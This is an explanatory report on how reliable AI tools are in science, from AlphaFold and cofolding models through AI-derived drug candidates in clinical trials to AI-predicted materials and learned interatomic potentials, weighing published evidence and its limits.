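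Experimenters still measure structures, and they deposited a record 20,975 in the PDB in 2025. RCSB PDB attributes the record partly to AI modelling tools and partly to better microscopes and faster crystallography.

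## Where does protein structure prediction stop being reliable?

A structure in the PDB is partly an interpretation. X-ray data give a map of where the electrons in a crystal are dense, and a crystallographer fits atoms into that map. When an AlphaFold 2 prediction disagrees with a PDB entry, either could be wrong. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues therefore compared 102 predictions with the maps themselves. They computed the maps with the help of AlphaFold predictions and without the published structures, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

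The published structures still fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. Some predictions were close to perfect, but others were wrong in places where AlphaFold 2's confidence was very high.

### Backbones and side chains

Much of the backbone error came from a slight warping of the whole chain. The median prediction was 1.0 Å from the published backbone, whereas two measurements of the same protein in differently packed crystals typically differ by 0.6 Å. When Terwilliger and colleagues corrected for the warping, both figures fell to 0.4 Å, so over short stretches a typical prediction matched the published structure about as closely as a second experiment would.

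The size of the error depends strongly on pLDDT, AlphaFold 2's estimate of its own accuracy:

| pLDDT | Median error of an alpha carbon | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Even among the residues predicted with the highest confidence, one in ten is well out of place. Only 36% of the residues in human proteins reach that level, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*. Many of the other residues in human proteins probably have no fixed shape, in which case an experiment wouldn't show one either.

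Side chains are less reliable. To separate side-chain errors from backbone errors, the team attached each predicted side chain to the measured backbone. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains differed from the published ones by more than 1.5 Å, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the maps. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. Predictions were just as likely to be wrong for residues that biologists had singled out in their papers, often because the protein's function depends on them.

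*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new ligands (small molecules that bind to a protein) in which AlphaFold 2's models led to about as many ligands as measured structures did, and the ligands were about as good. This is surprising because a drug mostly touches side chains, so errors in their predicted positions should matter for drug discovery. The models may have done well because they showed other shapes that the proteins also adopt.

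Predictions of single-chain backbones have little room left to improve. Entrants in CASP16, the 2024 structure prediction contest, missed no folds, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. They still had trouble with irregular stretches, fragments of longer proteins, and chains that change shape when they join another chain.

### From one chain to many molecules

DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2 for single chains, but within days of the code's release, users found that it could predict pairs of proteins if they joined the two sequences with a flexible linker. This works because residues that touch across two proteins can coevolve too, as couteiral explains. DeepMind soon released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for predicting complexes. The accuracy of predicted complexes then rose greatly at CASP15 in 2022, according to CASP (2026), the organisers' outline of their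 latest contest.

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs released in May 2024, also predicts the structures of complexes that include DNA, RNA and small molecules. AlphaFold 2's structure module moves rigid triangles of backbone atoms, which small-molecule drugs don't have. AlphaFold 3 instead starts with each atom in a random position and refines the positions by diffusion, the method GenCast uses for weather. The Pairformer, the network that guides this process, relies less on the sequence alignment than AlphaFold 2's Evoformer did. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) point out in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that dropping the parts specific to amino acids let AlphaFold 3 train on nearly all the structures in the PDB.

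Cofolding models predict the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. Within about a year of AlphaFold 3's release, other groups had built several very similar cofolding models, including Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. Boltz-1 became popular because its makers at MIT published everything, while AlphaFold 3's licence permits little beyond academic work.

For complexes made only of proteins, AlphaFold 3 did slightly better at CASP16 than methods built on AlphaFold 2, according to *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 made a very large number of attempts at each target. One leading method often got a complex right while another failed, so entrants could have improved their results considerably by choosing better among the predicted structures they already had. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than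 30% of the complexes were very hard and that each group got only about a quarter of those right.

Many of the hard cases were antibodies attached to their targets. An antibody is an immune protein that binds its target with a few loops at one end. The body makes antibodies by shuffling pieces of genes and then mutating them, so the loops and the target have no long shared history in which they could have coevolved. *Immune Proteins*, a summary by the software company Tamarind Bio of tests by Hitawala and Gray, reports that AlphaFold 3's predictions were highly accurate for 8.9% of antibodies and 13.4% of nanobodies, which are smaller.

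The structures of RNA and DNA are also hard to predict. CASP's organisers write that in 2024 deep learning methods for these molecules were usually no better than older ones, and that both kinds of method failed badly when nobody had measured a related structure. New methods have been appearing quickly since then.

### Small molecules and the training data

AlphaFold 3's most impressive early result was in predicting where ligands bind. On PoseBusters, a standard set of test complexes, it placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 Å of their true positions, and 93.2% when the binding pocket was specified. A conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a specified pocket, placed about 60% within the same distance.

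Later work made this look less impressive. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that had become public after the training data of four cofolding models ended. Laboratories often publish many near-copies of one structure, so a complex released later can still closely resemble one in the training data. The team therefore scored the similarity of each complex to the training data by multiplying the share of the pocket that a training example has in common with the new complex by the degree to which the two ligands overlap in shape and chemistry. If a training example shares 80% of the pocket and its ligand overlaps by 50%, the similarity is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 on a scale of 100.

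All four models (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1) did steadily worse as similarity to the training data fell. On the same scale, 87% of the PoseBusters complexes scored above 50, which explains much of the models' high success rates on that benchmark. The usual precautions don't catch this form of data leakage. AlphaFold 3's developers had checked for similar protein sequences and similar ligands, but two proteins with quite different sequences can have nearly the same pocket.

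To test whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a docking program the true shape of each pocket. It did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, which shows that the physics of the unfamiliar ones was no harder. Docking isn't a ready substitute, though, because nobody has the true shape in advance. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training example, and for familiar complexes this did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 when only the ligand's position was scored.

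The models usually put the ligand in the right pocket but got its exact position wrong. They did better with common molecules, such as nucleotides and related molecules, which occur in many different pockets in the PDB.

### Filling in the pocket

Masters and colleagues took a more direct approach and altered the pocket so that the ligand should no longer fit. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged side chains in the pocket hold it in place. The team replaced all 11 residues in contact with ATP and gave the new sequence to AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, another cofolding model.

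In one version, every replacement was glycine, which has almost no side chain. All four models still put ATP in the pocket, though AlphaFold 3's placement became less precise and Boltz-1 shifted the charged end. In another, every replacement was phenylalanine, whose bulky ring fills the space. Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom still left ATP entirely inside the pocket. The other two moved it somewhat but kept it near the original site. Several predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

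The phenylalanine result is more damaging than the glycine result, because ATP can plausibly still sit in the glycine pocket but not in the one packed with phenylalanine. When Masters and colleagues ran physics-based simulations, ATP spent 61% of the time bound to the normal pocket and 42% bound to the glycine pocket, where the backbone continued to hold it. It never stayed bound to the phenylalanine pocket.

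CDK2 was in the models' training data, so they may have memorised it. The team repeated the test on MEK1, an enzyme bound to an inhibitor that was not in any of the models' training data. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered protein, but the other three kept the inhibitor in almost the same position however the pocket was changed. On a wider set of 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the ligand in the same position after each kind of change in more than half of the cases it had originally got right.

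This is partly because a database search with 11 altered residues finds the same related proteins as before, so the model receives nearly the same alignment and predicts nearly the same structure. But changing the ligand often had little effect too. When the team replaced ATP's negative end with a positively charged group, which the pocket should repel, all four models left the ligand in place. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket only when the team added more positive charges.

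Real drug chemistry depends on much smaller changes. Couteiral describes two versions of doramapimod, a failed anti-inflammatory drug, that differ by a single methyl group (one carbon atom with its hydrogens). The group twists the molecule into a shape that fits its target better, so the drug can block the target at a concentration 250 times lower. Older physics-based methods can reproduce the twist and estimate its effect on binding, but the AlphaFold-like models do not even predict the change in position.

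### Mutations, moving parts and the order of folding

*Structural Memorization in AlphaFold* describes a test of AlphaFold 3 on mutated versions of 200 proteins, in which the predicted structures stayed the same with up to 40% of the residues changed. That would often be correct, since natural relatives can keep the same fold with 70% of their residues different. But the researchers had chosen some of the mutations to destabilise the protein, and evolution would have removed those. AlphaFold 3 learned from proteins that survived evolution, so its training data contain few examples of chains that fail to fold.

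Many proteins also have more than one shape. Most of what biologists know about protein structure comes from samples at about −200 °C, but proteins in living cells flex and may need to switch shape to do their jobs. AlphaFold 3 usually predicts one structure for each input, and it can be the wrong one. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* cites E3 ubiquitin ligases, enzymes that are open when no ligand is present, as an example. Running the model repeatedly or altering the sequence alignment sometimes produces other shapes, but they may not be real.

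Adding a ligand does not reliably fix this. *Assessing State-Specific Accuracy of Cofolding Models for Kinases and GPCRs* tests four cofolding models on two protein families that are common drug targets. The models adjusted the pocket to the ligand well, but often got the state of the rest of the protein wrong. That could be a serious mistake for a drug meant to switch a protein off.

Some researchers instead train models on physics-based simulations of moving atoms, known as molecular dynamics. One such model, Microsoft's BioEmu, can produce a range of shapes, but it inherits the simulations' errors. Couteiral sees no real progress on the problem so far, partly because researchers have little reference data to test such models against. CASP17, the 2026 contest, included proteins with several measured shapes and others for which experiments give only rough evidence about their mix of shapes.

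A protein's final structure doesn't show the order in which its parts formed. Couteiral, who assembled a small benchmark from the few folding pathways that experimenters have worked out, argues that this order leaves no trace in the sequences of related proteins, so even a billion sequences would not reveal it. On this view, AlphaFold has solved structure prediction but not the problem of how proteins fold.

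### Is coevolution a ceiling?

Couteiral attributes most of these failures to the models' dependence on coevolution. AlphaFold 2 succeeded because it was extremely good at detecting this signal, and its successors still rely on it. The signal is strongest within one protein, weaker between two, much scarcer between proteins and DNA, and essentially absent between a protein and a drug. More engineering can't extract information that isn't in the evolutionary record, so Couteiral concludes that progress will stall until the models learn physics or get a new kind of data.

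In the results above, accuracy falls in roughly the order the essay predicts, and antibodies, whose loops have no useful evolutionary history, are among the hardest proteins. The ligand results fit too, since evolutionary data can help identify the binding pocket but not show how a new drug will sit in it. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) is also consistent with the essay. It found that general-purpose AI coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, but much less accurately without them.

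However, scarce data would produce much the same pattern. Like a new drug, ATP has no evolutionary history, yet models do better on common molecules of its kind, apparently because the training data contain so many examples. A new drug has neither an evolutionary history nor many training examples, so the failures with drugs can't show which matters more. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, had more than 25,000 additional PDB entries to train on, but Škrinjar and colleagues found it no better on unfamiliar complexes. This is evidence against the idea that more of the same data will be enough, but data chosen to fill the gaps could still help.

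The thesis is harder to reconcile with cases where models succeed without coevolution, as AlphaFold 2 often does with designed proteins. Antibody design also works, even though predicting how natural antibodies bind remains difficult. In one study from Baker's laboratory, AlphaFold 3's confidence score separated designs that worked from designs that failed with an AUROC of 0.86, meaning that a randomly chosen successful design would score higher than a randomly chosen failed one 86% of the time.

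Couteiral argues that the network needs coevolution mainly to narrow the search, then picks the best shape using something like a learned energy function. The search is already small for antibody designs, because the designer keeps most of the structure fixed and varies only a few loops, and for other designed proteins, because their folds are simple.

This reading is plausible, but it implies a less strict limit than the essay's summary suggests, because models can do without coevolution whenever something else narrows the search. The pocket tests also limit how much the learned energy function can explain, since a good one would have rejected ATP in a pocket full of phenylalanine. The function seems to work much better for proteins than for the contacts between proteins and small molecules.

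### Adding physics

One remedy is to impose physical constraints from outside the model. Boltz-2 and Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-2's predecessor, offer physical steering, which guides atoms away from overlaps and distorted geometry at each diffusion step.

Across the four models that Škrinjar and colleagues tested, 23.4% of predictions had ligand atoms too close to the protein, and 16% had part of the ligand in mirror-image form. The steering in Boltz-1x fixed most of these errors. But Boltz-1x put no more ligands in the right position than Boltz-1 did, and its accuracy fell just as much on unfamiliar complexes. Steering can keep atoms from overlapping, but it doesn't identify which of many possible positions the ligand binds in.

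IsoDDE, a drug-design system that Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026, is stronger evidence against a ceiling. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says the system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar group of Škrinjar and colleagues' complexes, those with a similarity of 20 or less. Dubach, in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, gives success rates of 50% for IsoDDE and roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3. On 334 unfamiliar antibody complexes, the company reports 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2.

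IsoDDE also predicted a hidden pocket on cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For 15 years, scientists had known of one main site where a drug could bind to cereblon. An experiment published in 2026 found a second, which opens only when a ligand is present. IsoDDE located both sites from the protein's sequence alone.

These are the company's own tests on cases with known answers, and nobody outside the company can run the system to check them. Scientific American calls it a major advance but notes that scientists building open tools can only guess how it works. Couteiral accepts the gains but still calls IsoDDE "AlphaFold 3.5", because its design seems close to AlphaFold 3's and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from private data. Even so, the doubled success rate on the least familiar complexes suggests that any ceiling is above AlphaFold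 3's level.

Academic groups are working on an open alternative. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes a cofolding model released in August with 717 new protein-ligand structures, which other developers can use to test their own models.

### Designing new proteins

Protein designers can choose problems that suit the models. Typically, a program such as RFdiffusion generates a backbone, and another such as ProteinMPNN finds a sequence to fit it. AlphaFold then screens the sequences, a step that raised success rates an estimated tenfold.

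Designing antibodies took longer. The company AbSci reported the first ones designed by generative AI in 2023, which couteiral calls a flop. About two years later, four companies (Nabla Bio, Latent Labs, Chai Discovery and Xaira) independently reported percentage success rates from the high single digits to the low double digits. Several of them reached these rates without a round of improvements in the laboratory. At 10%, a laboratory that makes 50 designs can expect about five that work, so a success rate that would be useless for prediction can be very good for design.

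The full results of AIntibody, a blinded contest for antibody design, appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* in August 2026. The winner, Aureka (2026), says in its own press release that its AI design surpassed the best experimental result.

Couteiral notes that designing a new protein to bind a given small molecule now appears easier than predicting how the molecule binds to an existing protein, since the designer can build an ideal pocket for it. But in competitions run by the company Adaptyv, the best predictor of whether a designed protein would bind its target was its similarity to structures already in the PDB. Designers may therefore be succeeding mostly with proteins that resemble known ones.

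### CASP17

CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau in 2024, so they built the 2026 contest around the weak areas. They gave immune complexes their own category and asked for target proteins with few known relatives. They also initially withheld the number of copies of each chain in a complex, because researchers often don't know it in a real project.

The competition's results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains, complexes and immune complexes. The team also ranked first at predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects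 from the models they produce.

The extra evolutionary information suggests that coevolution could still improve predictions, and the selection step addresses the weakness that CASP16 exposed. But rankings only compare the entrants with one another. Whether the plateau has ended depends on how close the best models came to the measured structures, especially for the antibodies.

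## Has AI delivered new drugs, materials or models of the cell?

A laboratory can often check a designed protein within months. A drug needs years of trials in people, and chemists must make a new material before they can measure its properties. AI now proposes candidate drugs and materials much faster than anyone can test them, a gap that Stanford HAI finds across the sciences. The number of candidates made, and how many of those worked, is therefore a better guide to progress than the number proposed. The same measures apply to a newer project, models meant to predict how a living cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change.

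### From a proposed molecule to a trial

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, called the target, and changing what it does. Developers use AI to choose the target, to design the molecule, or to decide which disease or patients to treat. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that design is the most common use, typically for a target biologists already know.

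Proposing a candidate drug takes little computing. A docking program needs about a second to fit one molecule into a protein's pocket, and one search tried 138 million molecules in about 44,000 processor-hours, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. More accurate physics-based estimates of how strongly a molecule binds can take tens of hours each on a graphics chip, so developers use learned models to choose which molecules to run them on. In an analysis of 10,000 similar compounds, running the full calculation on about 6% of them found roughly three-quarters of the best hundred and cut the computing cost from about $160,000 to under $10,000.

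Some early proposals did become molecules with real effects. One generative model designed inhibitors of DDR1, a human enzyme. Chemists made a few of them, several worked in cells, and one behaved well in mice. Critics objected that the model had relied heavily on existing knowledge of what binds to DDR1, and that the much-quoted timeline left out the months spent building the model. Halicin is a clearer example. A neural network trained to predict antibacterial activity identified it in a large collection of compounds, and it killed a broad range of bacteria in animals, although its structure is unlike that of existing antibiotics.

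A molecule that works in mice then has to pass three phases of human trials. Phase I tests it in 20 to 100 people to check its safety and find a dose. Phase II tests it in up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether to approve it. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* reports that clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years and that about 7.9% of drugs entering phase I are eventually approved.

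### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

The most widely cited count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, whose figures appear in *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 candidates that had entered trials since 2015. Few had finished a phase:

| Programmes | Phase I success | Phase II success | Source |
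|---|---|---|---|
| AI-derived candidates, since 2015 | 21 of 24 (about 87%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path* |
| AI-enabled candidates at small companies, latest three years | 75% | about the same as similar companies without AI | Roland |

How good these figures look depends on the baseline. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives industry success rates of 52% in phase I and 28.9% in phase II. In the FDA's guide, the shares of drugs that move on to the next phase are about 70% and 33%. A phase I rate of 75% is only slightly better than 70%, but in Roland's comparison with companies of the same size and type, the advantage was substantial.

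The samples are also small. If ten drugs enter phase II and four succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 12% to 74%. For 21 successes out of 24 in phase I, it runs from 68% to 97%. So the true phase I rate is probably above a baseline of 52%, but the phase II result is compatible with AI greatly raising the success rate, greatly lowering it or leaving it unchanged.

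If the pattern lasts, a plausible explanation is that the two phases test different things. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including its safety and how the body absorbs it and breaks it down. Phase II tests whether acting on the molecule's target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI has become good at designing molecules with the properties needed in Phase I but hasn't made it much easier to choose the right target.

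The choice of targets could produce the same pattern. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whoever designs the molecule. Roland argues in AI's favour that if it had merely pushed bad drugs through phase I, more of them should have failed in phase II, and they did not. This is a fair reply to the worry that AI only delays failure, but it doesn't answer Bender, because familiar targets should help in phase II as well. An average result there is, if anything, a little disappointing.

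Passing phase I is also no guarantee that a company will continue. DSP-1181, an AI-designed drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had a favourable safety profile, but its developers dropped it after phase I, as *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* recounts. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, and it got no further than an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

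### Rentosertib

The strongest case for using AI to choose a drug's biological target is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In this disease, scar tissue builds up in the lungs, and patients survive only three to four years on average after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the disease but cannot stop it.

Insilico used one AI system to analyse data on the disease and pick out TNIK, an enzyme, as a promising target, and another to generate molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how the design followed TNIK's structure, with one part of the molecule forming hydrogen bonds to a strip of the enzyme called the hinge and a water-repelling part filling a deep pocket. It took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate for further development, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor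 targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A phase I trial in 78 healthy people then found the drug safe enough to keep testing.

In the phase IIa trial, a small, early kind of phase II, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 centres in China to receive a placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug, and patients could stay on their usual medicines.

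After 12 weeks, patients on 60 mg once a day could force out an average of 98.4 ml more air after a deep breath than at the start, while those on the placebo could force out 20.3 ml less. This measure is called forced vital capacity. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), an account from the Beijing hospital that led the trial, also reports less coughing at that dose. The most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, each in 14.8% of patients.

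This disease normally only gets worse, so the improvement is encouraging, as is the gap of nearly 119 ml between the groups. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could shift its average considerably. Testing three dosing schedules also made it more likely that one would look effective by chance. The trial mainly tested safety, with lung capacity as a secondary measure, and it lasted only twelve weeks, which is short for a disease that develops over years.

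A larger trial can settle most of these doubts. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in phase III. Researchers plan to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). This time the main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over the year. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, a wait about twice as long as the 18 months that the AI-assisted discovery took.

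### Zasocitinib and the position in late 2026

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now owned by the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to reaching patients. In its two main phase III trials, 69 to 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13% on a placebo. AJMC (2025) reports that about 30% of those on the drug had completely clear skin. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an existing pill that blocks the same enzyme, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, against 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA has given the drug a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

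The drug clearly works, but how much credit AI deserves is disputed. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* describes it as an AI-driven design by Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and chose this one in 2020. Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". His reluctance deserves weight because a company has little to gain by playing down its use of AI.

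AI also had no part in discovering that blocking TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation, helps people with psoriasis. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, but so does Sotyktu, and a phase II trial published in 2018 had already shown that Sotyktu works against psoriasis. Nimbus settled on its compound two years later. Its contribution was a better molecule, which fits the pattern in the success rates, where computing seems to help more with the molecule than with choosing the target.

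As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Besides rentosertib, the phase III candidates include GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it "optimized using AI". The first patient in the GB-0895 trial received a dose in January, eight months before the first in the rentosertib trial. Insilico calls its rentosertib trial the world's first phase III test of a drug driven by generative AI, which is true only if the definition excludes GB-0895. Developers have no agreed standard for how much AI must contribute to a drug for it to count as discovered or designed by AI.

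Faster discovery has a limited effect on how long a drug takes to develop. If a typical drug takes 12 years, of which 8.3 are clinical development, halving the remaining 3.7 years cuts the total to just over 10. According to Scientific Computing World, the computational scientist Peter Coveney argues that finding candidates was never the main obstacle. Roland's industry figures are consistent with that, since development times grew in 2025, partly because trials took longer to recruit patients. AI could still save more time and money by preventing failures than by speeding up discovery, but that would require better results in phase II and III trials.

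### GNoME's 380,000 crystals

Materials scientists still have to make any material that AI predicts, though they don't need to recruit patients. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the GNoME system to predict about 381,000 new stable crystals. Scientists previously knew of about 48,000.

A crystal is stable, in the sense used here, if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into some mixture of other substances. Suppose elements A and B have a known compound AB, with an energy of −1.0 electronvolt (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements, and someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A. Half of the atoms would be at −1.0 eV and half at 0, for an average of −0.5 eV per atom. A₃B is therefore stable if its calculated energy is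 −0.6 eV per atom, but if it is −0.4, the compound will tend to break down into AB and A, possibly very slowly.

GNoME generated candidate crystals by swapping elements in known ones and by other, more random methods. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, and the team checked the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), a standard but slow method for calculating energies from approximate quantum physics. Each round of results was added to the training data, which improved the network. By the end, its energy estimates were typically within 0.011 eV per atom of DFT's. The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known crystals. About 381,000 of them were still stable when the comparison also included the other new crystals, some of which had lower energies.

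Other laboratories had already made 736 of GNoME's crystals, which is good evidence that its predictions can be right. But those crystals are about 0.2% of the list, and the laboratories found them without GNoME.

Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined part of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and many contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which few manufacturers would want to use. They still considered the basic approach sound and expected such a long list to contain some novel compounds. But they objected that a list of stable compositions isn't yet a list of materials, because a material has to be useful.

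DFT stability calculations also leave out how a material is made. They describe a perfect crystal at absolute zero, whereas a chemist heats powders in a furnace, where a different compound may form first. Even a stable crystal may be impractical to make.

### A-Lab and MatterGen

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was an attempt to make new materials faster. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. Software chose the recipes, partly from the published literature, and judged whether each attempt had worked. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

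Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software had interpreted some of the X-ray patterns poorly. A larger problem was disorder, in which two similar elements share positions in a crystal at random. This is common in real crystals, but the predicted crystals had each element in its own fixed positions. A predicted "new" compound may therefore turn out to be a disordered material that chemists have known for years.

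The two versions can have the same chemical formula and very similar X-ray patterns, so an automatic analysis that looks only for the ordered version can easily mistake the other for it. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could have analysed the samples more carefully, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. A-Lab did show that robots can carry out much of the routine work, but the result became famous for its claims of novelty, which are much weaker.

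Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model, like AlphaFold 3 and GenCast. It proposes crystals by starting with random atoms and gradually arranging them. Users can specify a property, such as a certain stiffness, instead of searching a long list of crystals for it. Its structures were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those from earlier generative methods.

*A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), by Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, reports one laboratory test. The team used their model, MatterGen, to propose materials with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. Their partners in Shenzhen made one of these, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. That is a respectable result for a first attempt, though it covers only one material. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that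 the compound was essentially a disordered oxide that chemists had described in 1972, and that it was in MatterGen's training data. If so, the test still shows that MatterGen can find a material with roughly the right stiffness, but not that the material was new.

### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, a study of an industrial laboratory seemed to show that AI helped scientists develop useful materials. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, one group at a time, in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and new product prototypes rose by 17%. Prominent economists praised the paper, and journalists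 reported it widely.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The university gave no details, citing privacy rules. The paper's figures therefore cannot count as evidence. This does not show that AI fails to help materials scientists, but the study had appeared to be the best evidence that it does. The study also measured patents and products from a working laboratory, which other papers had left out.

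### Learned interatomic potentials

In chemistry and materials science, AI has a better record at a less publicised task, simulating how atoms move. Researchers often need such simulations, for example to see how lithium travels through a battery or how a molecule reacts on a metal surface. To run one, they need to know the force on every atom at every moment.

The forces follow from the energy. Every arrangement of atoms has an energy, and the atoms push towards arrangements where it is lower. For two atoms a distance *r* apart, the force is

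*F* = −d*E*/d*r*,

the rate at which the energy *E* falls as the atoms move apart. Suppose the energy is −4.00 eV at a distance of 1.00 Å and −4.02 eV at 1.01 Å. It drops by 0.02 eV over 0.01 Å, so the force is 2 eV per ångström, pushing the atoms apart. A simulation uses such forces to move each atom a tiny distance, then calculates the forces again, often millions of times.

DFT can supply the energies and forces, but in its usual form the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes each step about eight times slower. Older formulas that treat bonds as springs are very fast but usually cannot describe bonds breaking or forming. A learned interatomic potential is a neural network that estimates the energy from the positions of the atoms. It commonly estimates each atom's share of the energy from its near neighbours and adds up the shares,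 so doubling the atoms only doubles the computing time.

Researchers train the network to match the energies and forces that DFT calculates. The force on each atom has three components, so one calculation on 100 atoms provides 300 force values as well as the energy. Researchers with enough computing power can produce more training data without doing laboratory experiments.

OMol25, from Meta and several partners, is the largest collection of DFT calculations on molecules so far. Its more than 100 million calculations cover 83 elements and structures of up to 350 atoms, and took about six billion processor-hours. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of the partners, says potentials trained on such data can produce results of DFT quality about 10,000 times faster.

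How accurate a potential must be depends on what it is used for. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes Matbench Discovery, a test in which models pick out the stable crystals from a large set of candidates. Its main score, F1, combines the share of stable crystals that a model finds with the share of its picks that are stable, and a perfect model scores 1. Learned potentials did best in the original comparison, with a top score of 0.82, and later ones passed 0.9.

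Near the boundary, even a small error can make an unstable crystal appear stable. In the A₃B example, a crystal with a true energy of −0.49 eV per atom is just unstable, but a model that is off by 0.02 may predict −0.51 and classify it as stable. Riebesell and colleagues found that models with a low average error could still make many such mistakes, because many candidates lie close to the boundary.

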